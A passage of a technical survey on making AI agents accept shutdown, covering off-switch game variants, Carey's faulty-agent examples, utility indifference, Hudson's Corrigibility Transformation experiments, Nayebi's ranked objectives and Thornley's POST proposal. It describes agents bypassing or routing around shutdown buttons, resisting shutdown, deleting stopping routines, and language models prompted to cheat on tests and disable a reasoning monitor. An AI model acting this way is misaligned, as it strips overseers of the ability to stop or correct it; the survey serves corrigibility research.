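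The original result still holds in one important case, when the assistant's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows. Some optimal pair of policies then has the assistant always wait. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to what the assistant knows, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. Between these extremes, the assistant does not necessarily defer more as the human learns more.

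The example is a variant of the file-deletion game described earlier. The human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has written code of type A or type B. The assistant sees the code type but not the operating system version. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

| | Code of type A | Code of type B |
|---|---|---|
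| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. Running the code on a version that starts with 1 loses points on average, so the human refuses to run it on those versions and agrees on version 2.0. The assistant does best by always waiting. The code then runs in the two cases on the bottom row, for an average payoff of 6/6 = 1.

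Suppose the human can now see the full version number. The best human policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two. The assistant's best policy is to run type A code without asking and to wait with type B. The payoffs are 1 − 2 + 3 for type A and 0 + 3 + 3 for type B, so the average over the six cases is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant always waited, the highest possible average would be 7/6.

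The assistant bypasses the switch because of the top left cell. On version 1.0, the human refuses all code, since type B would lose 5 points and the human can't tell the types apart. The assistant can, so it runs type A code without asking and gains the 1 point that the human would have turned down. When the human knew less, this was not worthwhile, because it would have gained 1 point on version 1.0 but lost 2 on version 1.1, where the human would have refused. The better-informed human agrees to run the code on version 1.1, so those 2 points are lost whether or not the assistant asks.

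As in the earlier version of the game, the human is perfectly rational, and the assistant avoids the switch only because the human lacks information. Garber and colleagues show that such cases also arise with a simpler human who infers nothing from the assistant's asking.

If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always waiting is again optimal. When communication is limited, however, Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant send more messages sometimes makes it wait less. An invented example shows how. The assistant knows which of three plans it has, and the human knows which of four situations they are in. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and abandoning the plan gives a payoff of 0.

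| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Situation 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is always to wait. The human agrees only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.

If the assistant can choose between two messages, its best strategy is to use them to distinguish plan X from plan Y, the plans for which a wrong decision lowers the payoff most. It carries out plan Z without asking, because if it waited, plan Z would have to share a message with X or Y and the human would sometimes misjudge it. The average payoff rises to 39/12 = 3.25, but the assistant waits in only two thirds of cases. With three messages, it can name every plan, so it always waits again, and the average payoff is 43/12, or about 3.58.

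In both examples the human ends up better off when the assistant defers less. Garber and colleagues object that a payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about, so an assistant that bypasses the switch to maximise the payoff may be acting against the human's wishes. A toy experiment needs to measure reward and deference separately. If an agent asks less often after the experimenter gives the simulated human a better view of the grid, the training may still have worked perfectly. The next section covers a different remedy, in which Nayebi uses a multi-step version of this game for an agent that ranks its objectives in strict order.

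### When the agent has the wrong idea of what the human wants

So far, the agent may have been unsure what the human wants, but its beliefs have been reasonable. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent maximises a human's reward that it has to infer.)

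Carey uses a supervision POMDP, where the human recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to follow it. The hidden part of the state is a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. A safe action is worth 1 point. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ points, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The agent has the correct formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise, its formula has a sign error, 2 + 52θ, and it does not consider that the formula might be wrong.

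The test is whether the human has any policy with a positive average reward, and without a shutdown button there is none. The faulty agent estimates that the risky action is worth at least 2 points for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the action loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the human earned 2 points in every other case, this would add only 1.9.

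Carey then adds a button that the human can use after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the loss occurs, and tries several ways of making it work:

| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does when the human wants it to stop | Can the human's average reward be positive? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | No |
| The agent is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
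| Hard-coded, but a path leads round the button | Takes the path | No |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an agent with the correct formula | No, it is 0 |
| Same, with compensation equal to the reward for continuing, and a path that costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Same compensation, with a path that gains a little | Takes the path | No |

In the first row, the agent's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because continuing is the better choice under both possible values. The agent is certain of the formula, so the human's instruction cannot change its belief about it. The last two rows show a simple form of utility indifference, and the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button happens to raise or lower the agent's utility by a trivial amount.

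These examples do not contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the agent has the right beliefs. Any method fails if somebody implements it wrongly, but people want an off switch precisely for the cases where something else has gone wrong. A switch that works only when the rest of the agent is free of errors is therefore of limited use.

A better reply is to make the agent doubt its formula. Suppose the faulty agent knew that its formula had a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In Carey's game, the agent assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time. If the formula were correct, the human would have no reason to order a shutdown, since continuing would be worth at least 2 points. By Bayes' rule, a shutdown order would therefore raise the agent's probability of a sign error from 10% to more than 80%. Stopping would then be its best choice by a wide margin.

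This reply works for mistakes that the designer has thought of. Carey describes one that is harder to anticipate, in which the agent's model treats two different actions as the same. The human keeps choosing the better action, and the agent, which cannot tell them apart, concludes that it predicts the human perfectly. When it takes over, it always carries out the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down, and no amount of uncertainty about rewards will correct this. Carey concludes that the agent needs a small shutdown module that people can verify and that works even when the rest of the program is faulty. The agent also needs a slight incentive to keep the module. The paper leaves open how to build one that the agent will not bypass.

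### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game assumes that play ends after one decision and that asking the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing both assumptions, and relaxing either one can remove the incentive to defer.

In a game of 100 rounds, an agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 point each time and the other worth +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad action first, and the human, who can only agree or switch it off, tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for the rest of this round and propose the other action in the next. If it thinks the other action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 points, compared with 0 for switching off.

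The remedy is to let the human give a third answer, "not this action, but stay on". A rational human will then order a shutdown only if none of the agent's remaining options is worth taking, so the agent gains nothing by ignoring the order.

This works only if the human can judge everything the agent might do in the remaining rounds, and people find long plans harder to assess than single actions. In the two-probability version of the game, if the human is wrong 10% of the time and the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that is more than 90% sure its remaining work is worthwhile does better to ignore a shutdown order. So longer tasks can weaken deference even if the agent's beliefs are sound.

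The human could instead approve one small step at a time, which makes each decision easier but requires many more of them. If a question costs something, the agent should ask only when

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) > cost of asking

In the earlier example, where the agent was 90% sure of a gain of 10 points, asking was worth 2 points. For a routine step worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, asking is worth only 0.01 points. If each question reduces the score by 0.05 points, an agent that asks before each of 100 such steps loses 5 points to prevent an expected loss of 1. The optimal agent therefore takes routine steps without asking.

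Whether acting without asking counts as resisting shutdown depends on what the human can do without being asked. In the off-switch game, acting without asking removes the human's only chance to intervene. *The Oversight Game* (2025) keeps this feature in a game with many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent acts, the human cannot override it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead models the shutdown command as a part of the human's message that is separate from preferences about the task.

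In a gridworld where the human can press a button at any time, an agent that does routine work and stops when told is shutdown-corrigible, no matter how rarely it asks. The agent in the 100-round game is not shutdown-corrigible, because it stays on after the human has told it to switch off. Its failure is mild, though, because it sits idle and then makes another proposal, and never carries out the action the human rejected.

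## The view that the reward must be built so that shutdown costs the agent nothing

An agent that defers out of uncertainty must be unsure what people want and must learn something from their decision to press the button. A designer can try to avoid both requirements by changing the reward so that an agent with almost any goal loses nothing when someone shuts it down. Utility indifference is the oldest proposal of this kind. Hudson and Nayebi have since proposed designs meant to avoid its faults. Hudson trained agents in two gridworlds, and Nayebi proved theorems.

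### Utility indifference as a formula

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out Stuart Armstrong's original proposal. The agent has two utility functions. U_work scores the ordinary task, and U_stop scores how well the agent shuts down. The agent maximises

- U_work if nobody presses the button
- U_stop + θ if somebody does

The compensation θ is

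θ = V_work − V_stop

where V_work is the highest expected score the agent could get from working and V_stop is the highest it could get from stopping. Adding θ raises the score of every way of stopping by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the agent stops.

The compensation has to be exact because the agent may be able to influence p, the chance of a press. Its expected score is

(1 − p) × V_work + p × (V_stop + θ)

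The formula stops depending on p only when V_stop + θ equals V_work. In the earlier examples, θ could be somewhat off only because interfering with the button carried a penalty.

The designer also can't fix the compensation θ in advance. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns 1 point per room and nothing for stopping. With ten rooms left, the right compensation is 10. With three rooms left it is 3, so if θ is still 10, the robot gains 7 points by getting someone to press the button. θ therefore has to follow the agent's own estimate of what it could still earn. As Hudson notes, this gives the agent a reason to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expects a high reward just before shutdown.

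Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found another flaw, caused by the minus sign in front of V_stop. Suppose the cleaner can save 1 point by deleting its stopping routine, after which a press would send it down the stairs for a score of −50. V_stop falls from 0 to −50, so θ rises by 50, and the agent still expects V_work after a press. It therefore deletes the routine to save the point. The designer can prevent this by having the agent ignore future changes in θ, but Arbital points out that the agent will then disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different θ.

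Even a gridworld agent that can't edit or delete its own code has no motive to prepare for the shutdown button being pressed, as a later section discusses. Another section covers Koen Holtman's simulation of a planner that gets this kind of compensation for shutdown.

A designer might instead have the agent ignore the real probability of a press and use fixed weights, such as 0.75 for "not pressed" and 0.25 for "pressed". The agent then gains nothing by changing how likely a press is, but it can gain by choosing the conditions under which the button is pressed. In Arbital's example, the agent has a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button whenever the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent acts as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Arbital describes the general problem as unsolved.

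### The Corrigibility Transformation, step by step

Hudson pays the agent at every action instead of compensating it at the moment of shutdown. The method starts with an ordinary goal, which consists of a reward and a discount factor, and turns it into a new goal as follows:

1. The designer splits every action into two versions. One refuses any shutdown request that arrives during the action, and the other accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
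2. The agent predicts the total discounted reward it would earn under the original goal if it took the action and refused.
3. The designer pays the agent this prediction immediately, whether it refuses or accepts.
4. The designer adds a small bonus, δ, if the agent chose the accepting version.
5. The designer trains the agent with γ = 0, so that only the immediate payment counts. This is what "myopic" means here.

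The new reward for an action a is therefore

Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(a, refuse) if it refuses

where Q is the prediction from step 2. An invented example shows the effect. The task is worth 10 points, a shutdown request has a 50% chance of arriving, and the agent can block requests at a cost of 2 points. The bonus is 1 point.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment after the transformation |
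|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse requests | **10** | 10 |
| Work and accept requests | 5 | **11** |
| Block requests, then refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Block requests, then accept | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing, which loses no points, while blocking loses 2. The transformation keeps this ranking of working above blocking, then uses the bonus to move the agent from refusing to accepting. In theory, the size of the bonus doesn't matter because it is the same for every action.

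The agent receives the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not a shutdown request arrives. It therefore gains nothing by triggering requests, whereas it might if the designer rewarded it for actually shutting down. The agent must be myopic because it receives a new prediction and a new bonus at every step. If it counted those later rewards, it would lose all of them by shutting down. The agent can still carry out long plans, because each prediction covers the rest of the task at the original discount factor.

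Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal has no incentive to avoid requests and performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own preservation, and that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Interfering with the shutdown channel must also reduce the agent's reward, because otherwise the agent would do equally well by blocking the channel or leaving it alone.

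The method also removes the incentive for self-deception, since the designer can reward the agent after it chooses an action but before it carries it out. Any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal then comes too late to increase the reward. In an extension for agents that build other agents, each agent can also refuse requests sent to the agents it has created without losing reward, so it has no reason to build agents that resist. A penalty handles cases where resistant agents would take fewer resources to build.

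In practice, the agent has to learn its predictions. Because the designer uses the same prediction for both versions of an action, accepting always gives δ more reward than refusing, however bad the prediction is. The incentive to leave the button alone is less robust, because the agent will block requests if it wrongly predicts that it would get more reward after doing so.

The agent chooses whether to accept shutdown before any request arrives, so it never has to notice one. In the flat with the button in the hall, the cleaner would agree at every step to be stopped, and some other mechanism would have to relay the button press and stop the cleaner. Hudson's extension to POMDPs does not change this, because the proof only replaces the state with the agent's belief about everything except its goal.

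### The shutdown gridworld

Hudson's first experiment, the gridworld mentioned earlier, extends the off-switch level to two shutdown tiles. Each tile has a 90% chance of triggering and its own button to disable it. The *proper* tile sends a shutdown request that the agent can refuse, while the *improper* tile represents an unauthorised shutdown that it can't. The agent should disable the improper tile, leave the proper one alone, and accept a request if one comes.

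The agent is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. At each step, it chooses a direction and whether to accept a proper request. It earns 32 points for reaching the target and loses 0.5 for walking into a wall, with γ = 0.95. Hudson compared five versions:

- *standard*, with no change to the reward
- *small reward*, with 2 points for shutting down on a proper request
- *large reward*, with 128 points for doing so
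- *no refusal*, where the agent has to accept
- *transformed*, which has γ = 0, receives its prediction of the reward it would earn at γ = 0.95 if it refused, and gets a bonus of 8 for accepting

All versions first practised good routes for 512 episodes. They always refused shutdown in these episodes, but the training also gave some probability to the accepting version of each move. They then trained for 1,024 episodes on their own choices. The environment had four layouts, one for each combination of active and disabled tiles. Hudson repeated the training with 64 random seeds and tested the agents on the same four layouts, always using each agent's most probable action.

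These are the results for the two layouts where the proper tile was active, as percentages of the 64 runs:

| | Both tiles active: accepted shutdown | Refused | Disabled the proper tile | Only proper tile active: accepted shutdown | Refused | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | **89.06** | 0 | 3.12 | **92.19** | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 6.25 | 78.12 | 10.94 | 7.81 | 85.94 | 0 |
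| Small reward | 6.25 | 78.12 | 10.94 | 7.81 | 84.38 | 0 |
| Large reward | 9.38 | 75.00 | 10.94 | 9.38 | 82.81 | 0 |
| No refusal | 0 | 0 | 62.50 | 1.56 | 0 | 79.69 |

The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 57 of 64 runs with both tiles active and in 59 of 64 with only the proper tile active. Since the tile triggers 90% of the time, an agent that always accepts shutdown would stop in about 58 of 64 runs on average. The transformed agent never refused a request, and it disabled the proper tile in only two runs. With the proper tile off, it reached the target every time, so its tendency to accept shutdown did not make it worse at the task.

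The standard and small-reward agents behaved roughly as theory predicts. Shutting down earns two points, while the target is worth up to 32, so the agent does best to refuse. The no-refusal agent went for the button, as theory also predicts, but it was less competent. When only the improper tile was active, it reached the target in 62.5% of runs, compared with at least 96.88% for the others.

The large-reward agent's behavior is harder to interpret. With 128 points on offer, accepting a request at the tile is worth 0.9 × 128, or about 115 points, far more than the target, yet the agent refused in most runs. It had probably not learned that the reward existed, because it started out with a habit of refusing and could discover the 128 points only by accepting a request at one particular tile. The transformed agent received its bonus for accepting at every step. The experiment therefore shows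 that the transformed reward is much easier to learn from this starting point, but not how an agent behaves once it has learned about a large shutdown reward.

Such an agent should seek shutdown. If it crosses the proper tile and no request comes, it does best to step back onto the tile and try again. Even if this takes two extra moves, another try is worth 0.95² × 0.9 × 128, or about 104 points, compared with at most 32 for the target. Hudson's agents continued to the target instead because their learning was incomplete, although this looks like good behaviour, since the absence of a request may mean that people want the agent to continue. With more training, the agent might start going back to the tile.

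The agent could see the whole grid and which tiles were disabled, but not whether an active tile would trigger this time. There was never an existing press for it to discover, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would look for one. It also did not test whether the agent would stop after noticing a request, because the agent had to decide in advance.

Hudson varied only the reward for shutdown, not the 32 points for the target, the wall penalty, the discount factor of 0.95, the bonus of 8 or the 90% chance of a request. The results therefore don't show how far these other values can change before the agent begins to refuse or press the wrong button.

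### A change of goal, and the same idea in a prompt

The second experiment replaces shutdown with a change of goal. The agent collects fruit and earns 1 point for each piece, ripe or unripe. People supervise some of the unripe fruit, and picking a supervised piece has a 90% chance of sending an update. If the agent accepts the update, it switches to a policy trained to collect ripe fruit and avoid unripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit whether or not it is supervised, and accept the update.

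Hudson compared the same five versions, now with rewards of 1 and 64 for accepting an update and a bonus of 2 for the transformed agent. Hudson first trained a shared starting network for 131,072 episodes without updates. This training reinforced accepting and refusing equally. Each version then trained for 16,384 episodes of up to eight steps. Hudson ran the experiment with 32 seeds and tested each agent in 1,024 random environments for 32 steps. The table shows the percentage of test environments in which the agent accepted an update, by how many of the tiles around the trees held fruit.

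| | 60% of tiles | 40% of tiles | 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | **97.67** | **98.19** | **94.96** |
| Large reward | 96.41 | 88.01 | 74.41 |
| No refusal | 29.98 | 47.86 | 64.50 |
| Small reward | 5.11 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Standard | 5.13 | 5.01 | 5.14 |

In the setting with the most fruit, the transformed agent picked an average of 1.09 supervised pieces before the new policy took over. An agent that accepts the first update it gets would pick about 1.11 (1/0.9). The no-refusal agent picked only 0.33 supervised pieces, because it had learned to avoid the fruit that would change its goal. It also collected fewer pieces of ripe fruit, 5.44 compared with 8.09 for the standard agent.

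The large-reward agent accepted updates here, unlike in the shutdown gridworld. This supports the view that its earlier failure was a failure to learn. It also showed the side effect that theory predicts, often passing over a ripe fruit next to it to look for a supervised one, although it did not learn to head straight for supervised fruit. It accepted updates less often in sparse environments, which Hudson attributes to how rarely it encountered the reward.

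A later version of Hudson's paper adds a test with three language models on 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. The prompt told the models to cheat without getting caught by a monitor that read their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so on 87.5% of problems, GLM-5-Turbo on 100% and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. Hudson then changed the stated goal, telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The rates fell to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5 and 0% for the other two. Because the models were not trained on a transformed reward and the new prompt told them to leave the monitor on, this mostly shows that they follow instructions.

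### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi does not compensate the agent for shutdown. Instead, the agent scores points directly for leaving the decision to a human, and these points outweigh anything it could gain from the task. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game from the previous section, with the addition that the assistant can send messages. Its score is a weighted sum of five objectives:

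| Objective | Score in one round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in its ability to achieve a set of side goals, from −1 to 0 | 3 |
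| The task | Between −B and B | 1 |

The example weights, which are invented, assume that B is 1. Nayebi requires the weights to fall in this order, with gaps large enough to satisfy three conditions. Writing the weights as α₁ to α₅ and the size of the smallest possible impact penalty as c, these are:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

The example weights satisfy these conditions if c is 1. If the agent waits, it then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at the task. If it doesn't wait, it scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So it always waits, whatever the task reward is. If the smallest impact penalty were 0.1, the low-impact weight would have to be above 20, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

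Nayebi proves that with these gaps, the optimal assistant in a one-round game always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact low, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds regardless of what the human and the assistant each know, because the points for waiting don't depend on whether the human decides well. In the earlier file-deletion example with four combinations, Nayebi's assistant would forgo the gain from sometimes bypassing the human. If it could tell the human which version the code suits, waiting would give an average payoff of 2, versus 1.75 for bypassing without messages.

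The assistant waits for human approval before every action, even routine ones. The theorem, like the off-switch game it builds on, does not cover a hidden press of the off switch.

### What the no-go proposition rules out

Nayebi motivates the five objectives with an impossibility result. It states that no single stream of reward, whose discounted sum an agent maximises, can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every POMDP with these features:

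- an action OFF, after which the reward is 0 forever
- an action REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward
- catastrophic states that people consider bad but that earn the agent positive reward

The proof has a part for each feature. An agent will not choose OFF if it expects more than 0 reward from continuing. It will choose REWIRE because no other action gives as much reward. And if a very rewarding state lies behind a catastrophe, the agent will go through the catastrophe to reach it.

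The argument about OFF does not include a shutdown button, so it shows only that an agent with good prospects won't switch itself off, which is the right behaviour when nobody has asked it to. To show resistance, the proof would need a state where someone has pressed the button and continuing to work still yields more reward. A designer can prevent that situation by penalising work after a press, as in the earlier shutdown POMDP. The designer could also reward the agent for switching off, but Nayebi assumes that OFF has a value of 0, which excludes utility indifference.

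The argument depends mostly on REWIRE. It is sound for an agent that tries to maximize the numbers it receives, whatever they stand for. But an agent that judges the future by its current reward function would gain nothing from REWIRE, because changing the numbers doesn't clean any rooms. The catastrophe argument addresses a different problem, that a faulty reward can lead an agent into harm whether or not the agent accepts shutdown.

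The proposition also doesn't show that the number of reward streams matters. Nayebi's own agent adds its five objectives into a single number and, in the game with many rounds, maximises the discounted sum of that number. If REWIRE could replace that number with a large enough constant, the gain would outweigh any penalty for using REWIRE, as long as the agent gave any weight to later rounds. Nayebi avoids this by assuming that designers hard-code the objectives. A 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for changing them, but the penalty's size is limited because it is part of the low-impact objective.

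The result is therefore best taken as a warning about rewards that do not depend on the button and that the agent can tamper with. Many gridworlds have no action like REWIRE, and in those the proposition does not rule out a single well-designed reward.

### Learning errors, weight gaps and the horizon

For one round, Nayebi's bound on the effect of learning errors takes this form:

chance of a violation ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (control error + 4 × model error)

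A violation means that the agent acts or switches itself off without waiting, lies, or has an avoidable impact. The control error is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score. The model error is the largest difference between the learned score and the true one. The Δs are safety margins, which measure by how much the weights exceed the required gaps:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
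- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

With the example weights, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 2.33 × 0.05, or about 12%.

The model error has to be small in every possible situation. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the maximum. Shutdown presses may be rare in training, so an agent can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about what to do after one. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help if the errors in the weighted score also grow tenfold.

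With many rounds, a patient agent has a reason to act without permission. Suppose the human will shut the agent down if it waits this round but would approve everything later, and suppose all five objectives give 0 points after shutdown. With the example weights, waiting earns 7 + 4 = 11 points and then nothing. Acting without permission earns at worst −7 − 5 + 4 − 3 + 1 = −10 points this round, and then 12 points in every later round. If the game is long enough, acting is better once γ is above about 0.64. The agent earns points for deferring only while it is running, so when it is shut down it loses those points as well as the points for the task.

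To exclude such cases, Nayebi requires every safety margin to exceed

2 × M × γ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. This is the most that one violation could change the agent's later score. According to Nayebi, large enough weights can satisfy the requirement when γ is below 1/3, if c is 1. But that calculation raises one weight at a time, and the weights have to stay in order. Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄, and the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so Δ₃ is less than a quarter of M. The requirement therefore fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. Taking all three margins together lowers the limit to 1/11. An agent this impatient gives a reward two steps away less than 1% of its full value.

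Even below this limit, the error bound weakens quickly as the game gets longer. Nayebi multiplies it by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.05, this factor is 21 for two rounds and 168,421 for five. A violation in the fifth round lowers the discounted score only 1/160,000 as much as the same violation in the first, so an agent can break the rules late in the game and still score almost perfectly.

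These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a more patient agent might still defer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For such agents, Nayebi suggests capping the size of the rewards, known as clipping. Shrinking all rewards equally would not help, because the margins would shrink too. The cap would have to reduce what the agent can gain in later rounds relative to the current one. Hudson's method goes further and gives later rewards no weight, relying on the agent's predictions to keep it working towards distant goals.

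## The view that agents should be trained to have no preference about when they stop

The designs in the previous section leave the agent with a preference about shutdown but arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by acting on that preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no such preference. The agent should do its task as well as it can in the time it has, and be neutral about how long that time is.

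Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. Both of those depend on complicated human judgements. Training an agent not to resist shutdown, for example, requires judging whether it stayed on by pleasing its user, which is not resistance, or by manipulating its user, which is. The length of a run is much easier to measure. Thornley argues that the proposal would work even if the other two defences had failed and the agent's only goal was to make paperclips.

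### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A *trajectory* is everything that happens to the agent up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps it contains. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any two of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only the agent's behavior. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under POST, an agent that can pick its run length with certainty therefore chooses a length at random and then takes the best run of that length.

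Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can clean two rooms and stop after ten minutes, or clean three rooms and stop after twenty. It chooses at random. It would also choose at random between two rooms in ten minutes and five rooms in twenty, but it would always choose five rooms in twenty minutes over three. No single scale of points can describe these choices, because the two-room run would have to score the same as both the three-room run and the five-room run, while the five-room run scored higher than the three-room run.

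Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. The theorems of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley about incentives to prevent or cause shutdown assume complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between a short run and a long one only if it values them exactly equally, so the slightest improvement to either makes the agent prefer that one. A POST agent still has no preference between them, however much either is improved.

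### From POST to not paying for more time

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would sometimes resist, so random choice is not enough. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed run lengths. Whatever it does, it might stop early or late, and its actions only change the odds. If it gave a possible length zero probability, no evidence could change that estimate.

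The argument then goes from POST to shutdown in three steps:

1. The agent also lacks a preference between two lotteries that have no possible run length in common. This follows from POST and three further conditions that Thornley expects capable agents to meet.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes does not pay to change their chances. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally and so won't bribe the seller to rig the spin.
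3. The agent therefore never pays to make earlier or later shutdown more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.

More exactly, suppose that options X and Y leave the same run lengths possible. If X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one of them, a neutral agent always chooses X. Thornley's example is an agent that makes paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down:

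| | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the neutral agent allows it.

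Comparing options this way can lead to bad decisions when the choice affects which column comes about. Thornley discusses a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not you return to a smashed windscreen, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should pay because paying makes the damage less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer an intact windscreen without the $10 to a smashed one with it, whereas a POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one. This works for an agent that fully satisfies POST, but an agent with even a moderate preference for long runs is in the car owner's position and has a reason to pay to make them more likely.

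Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting sets back its work. In the example, resisting took one paperclip's worth of work. Thornley suggests that people can make sure that preventing or causing shutdown always sets the agent back at least a little. Without any setback, a neutral agent may resist, and if resisting also helps with the task, it will. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's quickest route to a dirty room runs over the cable of its own stop button and breaks the cable. The cleaner gets more done that way however long it runs, so a neutral cleaner takes that route. A gridworld designer can put the button out of the way, but in a larger environment the designer would have to foresee every such shortcut.

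Neutrality also leaves many ordinary decisions open, because it applies only when one option is at least as good at every length. Suppose the cleaner can start work at once and clean four rooms in a short run or six in a long one. If it fetches a better brush first, it cleans two in a short run or nine in a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up each option's value across all possible lengths and picks the option with the highest total. In this case the agent fetches the brush, because that option totals 11 rooms and starting at once totals 10.

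This sum does not include the actual odds of an early shutdown. If there were a 99% chance of a short run, the cleaner would still fetch the brush and clean about 2.1 rooms on average instead of 4. Training could give some lengths more weight than others, but the weights would not change if the agent learned of an early shutdown. An agent that planned around the odds would be more useful, but Thornley's condition requires the agent to ignore them so that it has no reason to change them.

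### A reward that falls with repetition

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and several co-authors designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Cullen and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid where the agent has two steps before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent plays this grid many times in a row, and its reward for collecting a coin is

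λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- *i* is the number of the current run in the series;
- *a* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one;
- *k* is the number of run lengths available, here 2;
- *c* is the value of the coin;
- *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length;
- *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The first factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen more often than average and raises it for one chosen less often. The following table shows the calculation for two series of four runs with λ = 0.9. In both, the agent always collects the best coin it can, so c/m is 1.

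| Run | Always long: exponent | Reward | Long, short, long, short: exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.00 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.90 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.85 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1.05 |
| Total | | 3.7 | | 4.1 |

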